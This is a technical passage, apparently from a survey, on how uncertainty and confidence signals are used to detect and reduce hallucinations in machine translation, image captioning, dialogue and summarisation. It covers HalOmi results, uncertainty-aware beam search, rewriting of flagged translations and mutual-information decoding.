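An AUROC of 0.377 means that the German–English model was usually more confident in its hallucinations than in its other outputs. On inspection, Xu and colleagues found that the confidence score could be low for a faithful translation with rare words and high for a hallucination with common ones. Legal text is full of rare words, which may explain why the score did worse on German–English.

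It is unclear how much of the difference from the earlier results comes from the domain. Guerreiro and colleagues used log-probability to find some of their candidates, so their dataset was bound to include some low-confidence hallucinations. Xu and colleagues did not select candidates this way, and they describe their score only as the model's probability, so they may not have normalised it for length. But their result agrees with Fomicheva and colleagues' finding that average sequence log-probability hardly changed between familiar and unfamiliar Estonian text.

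Their own classifier is a tiny network with fewer than 400 parameters. Its most useful input is how much the pattern of source contributions changes as the translation model generates its output. The model draws on different source words at different steps of a normal translation, but tends to rely on the same few words throughout a hallucination. To measure this, they average the contributions over short stretches of output and calculate the cosine similarity between neighbouring stretches. Without this input, the AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.766 for German–English and from 0.965 to 0.800 for English–Chinese.

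Xu and colleagues also found evidence against the idea behind ALTI+, that a model relies less on the source when it hallucinates. When they caused hallucinations by corrupting the source sentences, the total source contribution was slightly higher than for normal translations. They estimated contributions with a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, and the hallucinations were artificial, so the result doesn't overturn the German–English figures for ALTI+. But it suggests that a model can depend heavily on the source and still fail to translate it.

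A small test under more realistic conditions used 10,000 ordinary English news sentences translated into Chinese, but it did not include model probability. Of the 20 translations each detector ranked most suspicious, 35% were hallucinations for LASER and 45% for each of the two classifiers. In a second comparison, each detector flagged 1% of translations, and only flags shared by two detectors were kept. The source-contribution classifier and LASER together reached a precision of 89%, which corresponds to eight correct flags out of nine. Combining detectors this way can make the flags trustworthy, but the number of hallucinations it missed is unknown.

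### Eighteen translation directions

The German–English dataset covers one language pair with plenty of training data. The *HalOmi* dataset (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) extends the test to 18 translation directions, using translations from a 600-million-parameter version of the multilingual model NLLB-200. Ten directions are between English and Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish, for which training data is abundant. Six are between English and Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, for which it is scarce. The last two are between Spanish and Yoruba, and the model was trained on no direct translations between them.

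Annotators gave each translation one of four labels: no hallucination, one or two hallucinated words, a partial hallucination of at least three words, or a full hallucination. This definition is broader than the German–English taxonomy because a single invented word counts as a hallucination. Annotators treated a word as hallucinated rather than mistranslated if they could find no plausible connection between it and any word in the source. The evaluation measure, a generalisation of AUROC, is the share of translation pairs with different labels in which the detector ranks the worse translation as more suspect.

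Dale and colleagues published the results for hallucinations as a chart. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers, along with those for its own method.

| Detector | Much training data | Little training data | Spanish–Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
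| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| OTTAWA | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Of the detectors that had seemed best on German–English, sequence log-probability was the most stable. It scored between 0.83 and 0.95 in the ten translation directions with much training data, while ALTI+ scored between 0.36 (English–Russian) and 0.97 (English–German). Dale and colleagues conclude that the earlier reported improvements over log-probability depended on the use of a single language pair.

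The scores for individual directions are uncertain because each direction has only 144 to 197 labelled translations, and in some as few as 3% contain a hallucination. With five hallucinations and 150 sound translations, a score of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.10. The averages are more reliable, but they are stronger evidence that log-probability is a good default than they are for any ranking within one direction.

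Many external detectors failed on the languages with little training data, presumably because they had seen too little of those languages themselves. XNLI dropped almost to chance, and LaBSE fell from 0.89 to 0.66. Model confidence also became much less useful, with log-probability falling to 0.70, only slightly above LaBSE.

BLASER 2.0-QE was the exception. It predicts how similar a source and its translation are in meaning, using sentence vectors from a massively multilingual encoder. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers trained it on about 123,000 human-rated translations from 24 systems and 62 language pairs. It led on the languages with little training data and matched the best earlier detectors on the others.

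OTTAWA needs neither access to the translation model nor human ratings. It matches each word of the translation with a word in the source or with an artificial "null" word, then counts the unmatched words. A high count in the translation suggests hallucination, and a high count in the source suggests an omission. Sequence log-probability detects omissions poorly, with an average score of 0.56.

Model confidence can be higher for a hallucination than for a correct translation. In one English–Spanish example, the model correctly left "Kemet.", an ancient name for Egypt, unchanged, with a sequence log-probability of −2.76. In another, the source was only a timestamp, but the model wrote a sentence about a social security bill, with a higher log-probability of −2.40. The other detectors scored the correct translation higher. Source contribution was 0.69 for the name and 0.23 for the invented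 sentence, and LaBSE similarity was 1.00 and 0.09, respectively.

Dale and colleagues point out that very short inputs are rare in the model's training data, so its confidence is low even when it translates them correctly. A threshold set on full sentences will therefore flag many correct translations of titles, names and interjections. A separate threshold for very short inputs should reduce the problem, but it has to be set using scores on similar inputs.

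### Natural and induced hallucinations

Hallucinations are so rare that researchers may want to induce them for testing. Dale and colleagues checked whether induced hallucinations give the same results as natural ones. They multiplied the output of the model's source-attention layers by 0.3 to weaken the source's influence, then had people label the resulting translations under the same guidelines.

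| Detector | Natural | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Log-probability detected natural hallucinations better than source contribution did, but source contribution did better on induced ones. The two sets also contained different proportions of each type of error. When Dale and colleagues matched the proportions, the better method still differed between the sets. Log-probability scored 0.81 and source contribution 0.77 on natural hallucinations, while on induced ones they scored 0.76 and 0.83.

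The test almost guarantees an advantage for ALTI+, because it induces hallucinations by weakening the source signal, and ALTI+ measures source contribution. Natural hallucinations can have other causes, so choosing a detector by its results on the induced set would have meant choosing the one that is worse at detecting natural hallucinations.

Detectors trained on artificial errors can fail in a similar way. Guerreiro and colleagues tested one trained to spot words that another model had replaced in otherwise good translations. It was one of the worst at finding natural hallucinations, and most of the translations it flagged were correct. The XLM-R classifier of Xu and colleagues, also trained on synthetic examples, worked for TED talks but not for legislation.

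Artificial hallucinations can help train a detector. Xu and colleagues trained their source-contribution classifier only on hallucinations they had caused with misspellings, odd capital letters and inserted words, and it worked well on natural ones in both language pairs. This may be because they corrupted the input and left the model unchanged, so the internal patterns were closer to those of a natural failure. However, the final comparison between detectors should use natural hallucinations.

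### Translation by large language models

The translation models in these tests are small, and Guerreiro and colleagues name the lack of larger pretrained models as a limitation of their work. The score itself transfers easily. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks* (2025) colours each word of a large language model's translation according to its probability and summarises the sentence with, among other measures, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

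$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)^{1/k} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is e to the power of the length-normalized sequence log-probability, so it ranks translations in the same order and has the same AUROC. The paper also uses the arithmetic mean, which is less sensitive to a single unlikely word. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the tenth has 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 0.81 and the geometric mean is 0.46.

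The perplexity results of Vashurin and colleagues showed that these models' confidence carries information about the quality of their translations. But that test measured quality in general, so it can't replace a test on labelled hallucinations.

Large language models may also hallucinate in ways that confidence is less likely to reveal. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* cites an earlier comparison across 100 translation directions, which found that these models' hallucinations mostly consist of output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. A model could assign high probability to every token of a refusal or an explanatory note. Untranslated text is a particular concern because the English–German models of Malinin and Gales copied French and German input with high confidence.

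Recent work on these models often uses external detectors. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a model against many examples of hallucinated translations, collected by having the model translate large amounts of text, scoring each translation with BLASER 2.0-QE, and keeping those beyond a fixed threshold. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which concerns conventional translation models, also prefers multilingual sentence vectors to COMET for finding hallucinations. This fits the *HalOmi* results, but a threshold on BLASER can also miss hallucinations, and a model trained on the ones it finds will not learn to avoid the others.

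Another approach is to ask a language model to judge the translation. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tested models from the Llama 3 and Mixtral families in this role. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) prompted models for more detailed judgments, either a list of the parts of a translation that may be wrong or a rating of each word from "very certain" to "very uncertain". These ratings are text the model generates, not probabilities from its output layer, so the evidence for sequence log-probability doesn't apply to them.

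Separate checks are a simpler way to detect failures to follow the instruction. *Finding the Translation Switch* uses separate prompts to detect untranslated source text, detect needless repetition, and identify the language of the output. The language check is especially useful alongside a confidence threshold because it doesn't depend on how certain the model was.

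## Penalising uncertainty during beam search

The detectors described so far score finished text. Xiao and Wang also used uncertainty to guide generation itself. Their method, uncertainty-aware beam search, subtracts a weighted uncertainty penalty from each candidate's score. A caption can then outrank a slightly more probable one if the models' uncertainty was lower while generating it.

### How the search works

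Ordinary beam search ranks candidates by log-probability alone. The modified search ranks them by

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

where u is the uncertainty added up over the candidate's tokens and λ is a weight of zero or more. With an ensemble, each step of the search works as follows:

1. Run every model on each of the B candidates, average the next-token distributions, and compute the uncertainty.
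2. Add this uncertainty to the candidate's running total.
3. Extend each candidate by every token in the vocabulary, and add the token's log-probability to the candidate's log-probability.
4. Subtract λ times the uncertainty total.
5. Keep the B extensions with the highest scores, and repeat until the candidates are complete.

Suppose candidate A has a log-probability of −4.0 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.12, while candidate B has −4.6 and 0.05. At λ = 0 the search is ordinary beam search, and A wins. At λ = 10 the scores are −5.2 for A and −5.1 for B, so B wins. They tie when the penalty exactly cancels A's lead in log-probability:

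$$\lambda = \frac{4.6 - 4.0}{0.12 - 0.05} \approx 8.6$$

The weight λ sets how much uncertainty counts relative to log-probability. At λ = 80, an extra 0.01 nats of uncertainty lowers a candidate's score by 0.8 nats, so the candidate has to be about 2.2 times as probable to make up for it.

### What the penalty can change

In the broccoli caption, the entropy after "broccoli and" was the same whichever word came next. All extensions of a candidate therefore receive the same penalty, so at that step the penalty can't favour "carrots" over "chicken", only a candidate that began differently. The choice of word still affects later penalties, because "chicken" may lead to a point where the models disagree more.

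One of Xiao and Wang's examples shows the search avoiding an error in this way. Ordinary beam search described a photograph as "a vase filled with flowers sitting on top of a table", although there was no table. With an epistemic penalty of λ = 20, the caption became "a vase filled with lots of white flowers". The search chose a caption without the phrase "sitting on top of" rather than replacing "table" with a better word, and the new caption also gave the flowers' correct colour.

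The penalty therefore has no effect with a beam of 1, where all the extensions come from a single candidate. It has no effect on sampling either, because it multiplies every token's probability by the same factor, e^(−λu), which cancels when the system rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Wan and colleagues object that the method is designed for beam search and can't be applied to decoding methods such as top-k sampling (drawing each token from the k most probable). This is a serious limitation for systems that generate text by sampling. However, the score can still be used with sampling, by generating several complete outputs, computing log-probability minus λ times uncertainty for each, and keeping the output with the highest score. The response ranking that Wan and colleagues proposed for dialogue works like this, but with a different score.

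### Choosing the penalty and its weight

Xiao and Wang tried penalising total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They used weights from 0.1 to 4 for the first two and weights of 10, 20, 40 and 80 for epistemic uncertainty, because the aleatoric and epistemic parts differ greatly in magnitude. Five models trained on the same captions usually make similar predictions, so their disagreement tends to be a small fraction of their average entropy, and a weight of 4 on it would hardly change the ranking.

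The weights therefore cannot be compared across penalties and, like detection thresholds, have to be chosen separately for each ensemble. A fair comparison of penalties uses settings that produce the same hallucination rate.

### Results on captions

For each of their four captioning ensembles, Xiao and Wang plotted CHAIRi against CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption's wording matches several human captions of the same image. As the penalty weight increased, both scores fell for every architecture, so the method trades caption quality for fewer hallucinated objects. Penalising epistemic uncertainty gave a higher CIDEr than penalising aleatoric or total uncertainty.

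For BUTD, they report enough detail to estimate how many correct object mentions each setting loses for every hallucinated one it removes. Multiplying the number of object mentions by the hallucination rate gives the approximate number of hallucinated mentions, and the rest are correct. The numbers removed are net, because a changed caption can also introduce new objects.

| Penalty | λ | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Hallucinated mentions removed | Correct mentions removed | Correct removed per hallucinated | Generic captions |
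|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Epistemic | 10 | 7,195 | 5.2% | 29 | 104 | 3.6 | 0% |
| Epistemic | 20 | 7,078 | 4.9% | 56 | 194 | 3.4 | 0.2% |
| Epistemic | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 113 | 303 | 2.7 | 1.5% |
| Epistemic | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 169 | 666 | 3.9 | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric | 0.4 | 7,051 | 5.1% | 43 | 234 | 5.4 | 0% |
| Aleatoric | 1.0 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 83 | 445 | 5.3 | 1.0% |
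| Aleatoric | 4.0 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 225 | 2,754 | 12.3 | 28.4% |

Deleting mentions at random would remove about 17 correct ones for each hallucinated one, since that is their ratio in the ordinary captions. Both penalties are more selective, and the epistemic penalty is clearly better. The published percentages are rounded, so the numbers of hallucinations removed could be off by about 7, which makes the ratios for the smallest weights imprecise.

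The two penalties differ most clearly when their hallucination rates are similar. With an epistemic weight of 40, the hallucination rate was 4.2% and the captions mentioned 6,912 objects. An aleatoric weight of 4 gave a similar rate, 4.1%, but the captions mentioned only 4,349 objects.

Much of that difference comes from generic captions, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". If the affected images were typical, generic captions account for about 70% of the object mentions lost at an aleatoric weight of 4, and for about half of the hallucinations removed. A caption that describes nothing can't contain a hallucinated object, so generic captions can lower CHAIRi. Anyone who tunes the weight should track the number of objects mentioned and the share of generic captions as well as the hallucination rate.

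At an epistemic weight of 80, generic captions account for only about 40% of the lost mentions. The remaining captions also became vaguer. Ordinary beam search described one picture as a wooden cutting board topped with lots of food, but the caption became "a cutting board that has a bunch on it". A weight of 20 had left that caption unchanged. Of the tested weights, 40 removed the fewest correct mentions per hallucinated mention removed. Doubling it to 80 removed another 57 hallucinated mentions but also 362 correct ones, more than six correct mentions for each hallucinated one.

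Mentioning fewer objects is not necessarily a defect. Even at an epistemic weight of 80, the captions mentioned more objects than the human reference captions in the same comparison, which mentioned 6,114 in slightly longer sentences. The lower CIDEr score is better evidence that the captions got worse.

### Results on tables

For ToTTo, Xiao and Wang penalised only epistemic uncertainty, again with five models. Human judges rated 100 randomly chosen sentences for each weight.

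| λ | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU | Less informative than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 92% | 40.1 | 34% |
| 10 | 84% | 83% | 33.6 | 41% |
| 20 | 80% | 73% | 27.4 | 52% |

The five-point gain in faithfulness at λ = 10 may be due to chance. With 100 sentences per setting, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size would have required about 940 sentences per setting, or fewer if every setting used the same tables.

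The penalty's harm is better established than its benefit. Between λ = 0 and λ = 20, fluency fell by 19 points, more than three standard errors, while faithfulness ended up one point higher. The share of sentences that were less informative than the reference rose by 18 points.

Xiao and Wang's examples show that the penalty removes both true and false statements. Ordinary beam search produced a sentence in which the actress Janet Gaynor won the Academy Award for best actress "for his performance in janet gaynor". At λ = 10, the sentence ended after "best actress", which removed both errors. In another example, ordinary beam search produced a sentence in which a competitor from the Virgin Islands received 164 points at the 2008 Summer Olympics. At λ = 20, the sentence gave only his name and score, omitting the place and the event even though the table supported them.

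Part of this shortening follows from the formula. Uncertainty is never negative, so each additional word either increases the total penalty or leaves it unchanged. If λ is 10 and the average epistemic uncertainty is 0.03 nats, the penalty subtracts an average of 0.3 nats per word from the score, in addition to the effect of the word's log-probability. The effect on BUTD captions was small, with the average length falling from 9.31 to 9.12 words at an epistemic weight of 80. A paragraph has many more places where the search could reduce the penalty by stopping early.

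### Why the epistemic penalty did better

Xiao and Wang suggest that penalising epistemic uncertainty steers the search towards text for which the model is well calibrated, whereas penalising aleatoric uncertainty steers it towards low-entropy predictions even where the data allow many continuations. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure calibration along the chosen paths.

The second half of the explanation accounts for the generic captions without assuming anything about calibration. A description of a busy street can continue in many acceptable ways, so it accumulates aleatoric uncertainty even if all five models agree on the options. A stock sentence accumulates little, because each model can predict the rest almost with certainty after the first few words.

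Suppose an ordinary caption accumulates 10 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and the stock sentence only 2. At λ = 4, the stock sentence gains an advantage of 32 nats, enough to beat a caption about 80 trillion times as probable, provided the stock sentence stays in the beam. The epistemic penalty offers some protection because it doesn't penalise variety when the models' predictions agree. But the predictions of models trained on the same data also agree on stock sentences, and generic captions did appear at a weight of 80.

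This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method with one large pretrained model. A single model gives only its own entropy, which the ensemble formula would count as aleatoric, so the version of the penalty that needs the least compute is also the most likely to produce generic text.

### An independent test on dialogue

Wan and colleagues compared uncertainty-aware beam search with their own response ranking, using GPT2-small on three dialogue datasets. The table shows the percentage of replies that their automatic classifier labelled faithful.

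| Method | FaithDial | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 66.0 | 43.2 | 12.1 |
| Uncertainty-aware beam search | 65.0 | 43.7 | 13.2 |
| Highest log-probability of five replies | 73.9 | 42.9 | 11.6 |
| Highest agreement among five replies | 71.6 | 44.8 | 13.2 |

They conclude that controlling token-level uncertainty cannot effectively reduce hallucination in this task. The FaithDial results support this, but the penalty brought small gains on the other two datasets. Ranking by agreement was the only method that helped on all three. It also improved with more candidate replies, reaching 78.1% on FaithDial with twenty instead of five.

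The choice of decoding method mattered more than any of these corrections. On FaithDial, replacing beam search with nucleus sampling raised GPT2-small's share of faithful responses from 66.0% to 91.2%, without any ranking or penalty. T5-base did better with beam search, at 99.3% compared with 87.7% for nucleus sampling. A team considering an uncertainty penalty should first check whether beam search suits its model.

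### Checking the object words of finished candidates

Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023) observed in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* that ordinary beam search remained the dominant method in image captioning after 2021. They left the search unchanged and checked its finished candidates. Using OFA, a Transformer that handles several image-and-text tasks, they started with the most probable of 25 candidates. If the confidence for any MSCOCO object in the caption was below a threshold, they rejected the caption and moved to the next one. If no candidate passed, they kept the most probable one.

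This avoids two weaknesses of the entropy penalty, which is the same for every possible next word and also counts uncertainty about harmless words such as "with".

Petryk and colleagues tested two measures of confidence. One was the probability the captioning model gave to the object word. The other came from an additional network, trained on reference captions to predict from the image and the whole caption whether a word was correct. They set a threshold for each measure so that at least 99% of the accepted objects in a validation set were correct.

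| Method | Large model: CHAIRi | Large model: CIDEr | Tiny model: CHAIRi | Tiny model: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable caption | 1.78% | 144.4 | 7.23% | 117.4 |
| Check by word probability | 1.24% | 140.7 | 6.86% | 115.8 |
| Check by trained network | 1.17% | 141.8 | 6.43% | 113.9 |
| No check, more training data | 1.38% | 153.3 | 6.83% | 119.8 |

For the large model, word probability alone reduced CHAIRi by 30%, nearly as much as the trained network did. For the tiny model, the reduction was only 5%, so a weak captioning model's word probabilities may be a poor signal of which words are hallucinated.

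The last row shows a strong alternative to both checks. Petryk and colleagues added the trained network's training data to the captioning model's own, and the captions improved on both measures. Checking still gave the large model a lower hallucination rate, but it makes sense to try training on any spare captions first.

The strict threshold also caused many unnecessary changes. With the large model, the trained network replaced the top caption for 5,401 of 20,252 images. Among those, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 6.78% to 2.81%, or from about 366 captions to 152. The check replaced about 25 captions to reduce the number with a hallucinated object by one, and over 93% of the captions it replaced had no hallucinated object. Some replacements used more general words, such as "vehicle" instead of "car" or "fruit" instead of "apples". Others avoided the word "table"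 because the annotators had missed the table in the photograph.

### Beam search in large vision-language models

Later work on vision-language models also adjusts beam search, but often uses signals other than entropy. *OPERA* (2023) adds a penalty based on attention patterns, meant to keep the model from relying too heavily on its own earlier text. It can also go back several tokens and choose again. In its own tests, ordinary beam search, with neither component, gave the worst results, and the penalty improved results more than going back did.

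In *From Uncertainty to Trust*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared *OPERA* with ordinary decoding and with their own method, Dropout Decoding. The table gives CHAIRi in percent for descriptions of MSCOCO images.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 12.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Beam search | 13.9 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| *OPERA* | 12.4 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Dropout Decoding | 11.7 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

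*OPERA* improved on ordinary beam search only for LLaVA-1.5 and did worse for the other two models, so a penalty tuned on some models may not transfer to others. *SAKED* (2026), which covers five vision-language models, reports that *OPERA* can't run on every one of them because their architectures differ. It also reports an average CHAIRi of 11.0% for greedy decoding and 11.7% for beam search. A method that modifies beam search therefore needs to beat both, since on some models it may only recover what beam search had lost relative to greedy decoding.

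Dropout Decoding applies the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to the image instead of the next word. Fang and colleagues convert each visual token i (roughly one per image patch) into a distribution qᵢ over words and compare it with the average distribution q̄ of all the visual tokens:

$$u_{\text{ep}}(i) = \sum_v q_i(v)\ln\frac{q_i(v)}{\bar q(v)}$$

This score has the same form as the divergence of an ensemble member from the ensemble's average, with patches of a single image as the members. A patch that differs from the rest scores high, whether or not the model has misread it. In one of their examples, a patch that the model linked to "Berlin" scored high, and one linked to "the" scored low.

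High-scoring patches carry the most specific information, so misreading them can do the most damage. Dropout Decoding hides patches at random, with higher-scoring patches more likely to be hidden, and chooses the next word by majority vote over predictions from three such partial views. To avoid losing good evidence, it first predicts a word with no patches hidden and protects any patches associated with that word. This extra step roughly doubles the computation, and Fang and colleagues also tested a version without it.

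On InstructBLIP, Fang and colleagues' method improved on beam search, the second-best method, by only 4%, well within the reported variation between runs. They describe the improvement over the second-best method as about 16%, but that is the improvement over greedy decoding. On LLaVA-NeXT, beam search had the lower CHAIRi. The clearest gain was on LLaVA-1.5.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, come closest to the original form of the method. They also rank candidates during beam search, but use a trained hallucination detector instead of entropy. One part of the detector estimates how likely an object is to be real from its position in the caption and how often the caption mentions it. A second part uses the model's attention and confidence, and Zohrabi and colleagues train it on data in which real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position. If g is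 the first estimate and f the second, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the object is real:

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{g}{1-g}$$

For example, an object early in a caption might have g = 0.9. Even if the internal signals point slightly the other way, with f = 0.4, the combined odds are 6 to 1 and the probability is 0.86. Late in the caption, where g might be 0.6, the same f gives a probability of only 0.5. A fixed penalty on entropy can't adjust for position in this way.

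Zohrabi and colleagues report fewer hallucinations than with methods that alter the model's attention, and no loss of fluency. The improvement suggests that the beam often already contains a faithful caption that log-probability ranks too low. But unlike the entropy penalty, the detector needs labelled objects for training.

Other methods use uncertainty for different purposes. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Captioning* (2022), despite its similar name, uses it to vary the beam size and save time. *CHASD* (Huang, Zhang and Luo, 2026) makes a second, corrective prediction only at steps where low confidence suggests it is needed.

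### Combining models without a penalty

The weights given to the models in an ensemble can also affect the output. In *Beyond Single Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined up to three different vision-language models and chose new weights for them at every token. They started with the model whose prediction had the lowest entropy and added another only if it lowered the entropy of the combined prediction.

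The approach of Li and colleagues treats disagreement between models very differently from an epistemic penalty. Suppose one model gives "fork" a probability of 0.9 and "spoon" 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Any mixture of the two predictions has higher entropy than the first alone, so the first model gets all the weight and the output is "fork". An epistemic penalty would lower the score of every caption that reaches this point because the models disagree. The approach works if the more confident model is usually right, but it can't protect against a model that is confidently wrong.

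In their tests on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image, accuracy rose by 4.2% to 6.3% over the individual models. The full method also contrasts each image with a noisy copy, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain. The models must share a vocabulary.

For translation and summarisation, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, still found a notable lack of methods that use uncertainty during generation. They build on minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates a set H of outputs and picks the one most similar to the others:

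$$\hat y = \underset{y' \in H}{\arg\max}\sum_{y \in H}\text{sim}(y, y')$$

To account for uncertainty about the weights, they fill H with outputs from several models. An invented detail that only one model produces then gets little support from the rest. The method has no λ to tune, and the outputs can come from sampling or from beam search. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works with models that return only text.

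Comparing the outputs takes most of the computation. With four models producing ten outputs each, comparing every output with every other requires 1,600 comparisons. Daheim and colleagues also tried a version that compares outputs within each model before pooling them, which requires 400.

The evidence on hallucination is mixed. With Gemma-2B fine-tuned for English–German translation, four models raised the LaBSE similarity between source and translation from 83.5 to 84.2. On XSum, a single conventionally trained model scored 27.5 on FactCC, which checks whether a summary agrees with its document. Four models scored 27.4 with full pooling and 32.9 with the version that needs less compute. Both metrics are automatic, so human judges would have to confirm that these differences mean fewer hallucinations.

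Low similarity scores can also be a reason to withhold an output, because they suggest that none of the candidates is reliable. In German–English translation, this signal failed completely with beam-search outputs from a single model. It worked much better with outputs from several models, and also worked with sampled outputs from a single model. Beam search tends to return near-copies of the same sentence, so a single model's candidates can be very similar even when they are all wrong.

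## Rewriting flagged outputs and changing the decoding rule at uncertain steps

An uncertainty penalty applies at every step of every output, so it also changes text that was already correct. Two alternatives leave confident text unchanged. The first generates the full output and replaces it only if the model's confidence was low. The second changes the decoding rule only at steps where entropy is high.

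### Replacing a flagged translation

Guerreiro and colleagues built a system of the first kind, called DeHallucinator, for translation:

1. Translate the sentence as usual and compute the sequence log-probability.
2. If the score is above the threshold, keep the translation.
3. Otherwise, translate the sentence ten more times with Monte Carlo dropout.
4. Score the ten new translations with COMET-QE and output the best one.

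They tested it on 200 flagged translations from their German–English dataset. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by two-thirds. Most of the ordinary translation errors also became correct, and almost all the correct translations stayed correct.

Dropout changes the model only slightly, so these results imply that a model that hallucinates on a sentence can usually translate it properly. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep defect. For the sentence about mobile phones, the stock phrase about friendly staff was replaced by a clumsy translation of the source, about phones that can do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing".

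Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. Guerreiro and colleagues think these hallucinations reflect something wrong with the model itself, because they often contain long stretches of training text.

In step 4, COMET-QE ranked the ten translations of a sentence better than sequence log-probability did. It was a poor detector of fully detached hallucinations, but detection requires ranking translations of different sentences, which is a different task. Ranking by log-probability left somewhat more hallucinations and fewer correct translations, though it needs no additional model.

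The extra computation is small because the system rewrites few translations. If it flags 0.4% of 100,000 translations and generates ten new translations for each, it generates 4,000 more, an increase of 4%. At 2%, the increase is 20%. But the system can't show a translation word by word as it is generated, because it must finish the translation before checking whether to replace it.

### Generating and ranking the candidates

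Dale and colleagues tested whether dropout is the best source of new translations. They compared it with a larger ordinary beam, sampling from all or part of the distribution, and two kinds of diverse beam search, which pushes the candidates to differ. Beam search with dropout clearly did best. A likely reason is that it still searches fully for probable text with each candidate, and gets variety from small changes to the model instead of from unlikely words. Quality was still improving at ten candidates, so generating more may be worthwhile when a sentence is important.

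They also compared methods of choosing among the candidates. The table gives average COMET scores for 150 sentences of each type, where higher is better.

| Ranking method | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Other faults | Already correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | −1.23 | −0.97 | −0.59 | 0.27 |
| COMET-QE | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.39 | 0.25 |
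| LaBSE | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.26 | 0.39 |

Fully detached hallucinations improved most with LaBSE, so ranking by COMET-QE may have been part of the reason they were hard to repair. Rewriting correct translations did little harm on average, and two of the three methods raised their score. These translations came from a dataset of suspicious outputs, though, so they may have had more room for improvement than ordinary correct ones.

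For a human evaluation, Dale and colleagues chose 200 sentences whose original translations were 55% hallucinations, 25% other errors and 20% correct. Three annotators labelled the original and rewritten translations without knowing which was which. All three ranking methods reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

The share of correct translations rose from 20% to 56% with LaBSE, 54% with COMET-QE and 49% with ALTI+. The difference between LaBSE and COMET-QE could easily be due to chance, but LaBSE left significantly fewer hallucinations (16% compared with 22%). ALTI+ removed about as many hallucinations as COMET-QE, so it is a reasonable choice for languages that no external model covers well.

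With COMET-QE, this procedure is essentially the one that reached 85% correct in the DeHallucinator test. It reached only 54% here because the sample was harder, and perhaps also because the annotators were different. Anyone deploying such a system should measure the repair rate on their own flagged outputs.

### Switching to mutual information when entropy is high

Rewriting discards a whole sentence, which is wasteful if only one word is wrong. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, proposed intervening at the uncertain word. They suspected that an uncertain summariser falls back on words that were common in its training data, whether or not the article supports them. The remedy is to prefer words that the article makes more likely than they would otherwise be. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures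 this:

$$\text{PMI} = \ln\frac{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{q(y_i \mid y_{<i})} = \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \ln q(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Here p is the summariser's probability, and q is the probability from a separate language model that sees the summary so far but not the article. The decoding rule subtracts the second term only if the summariser's entropy at that step, Hᵢ, reaches a threshold τ:

$$\text{score}(y_i) = \begin{cases} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) & \text{if } H_i < \tau \\ \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \lambda \ln q(y_i \mid y_{<i}) & \text{if } H_i \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

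Suppose an article reports an arrest in Swindon, and the summary so far is "A man has been arrested in". The summariser gives "London" a probability of 0.12 and "Swindon" 0.10, with the rest spread over many other words. The language model, which hasn't seen the article, gives them 0.20 and 0.02. Ordinary decoding prefers "London". With λ = 0.13, a value van der Poel and colleagues used for one of their models, the scores are

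$$\text{London: } \ln 0.12 - 0.13\ln 0.20 = -1.91$$

$$\text{Swindon: } \ln 0.10 - 0.13\ln 0.02 = -1.79$$

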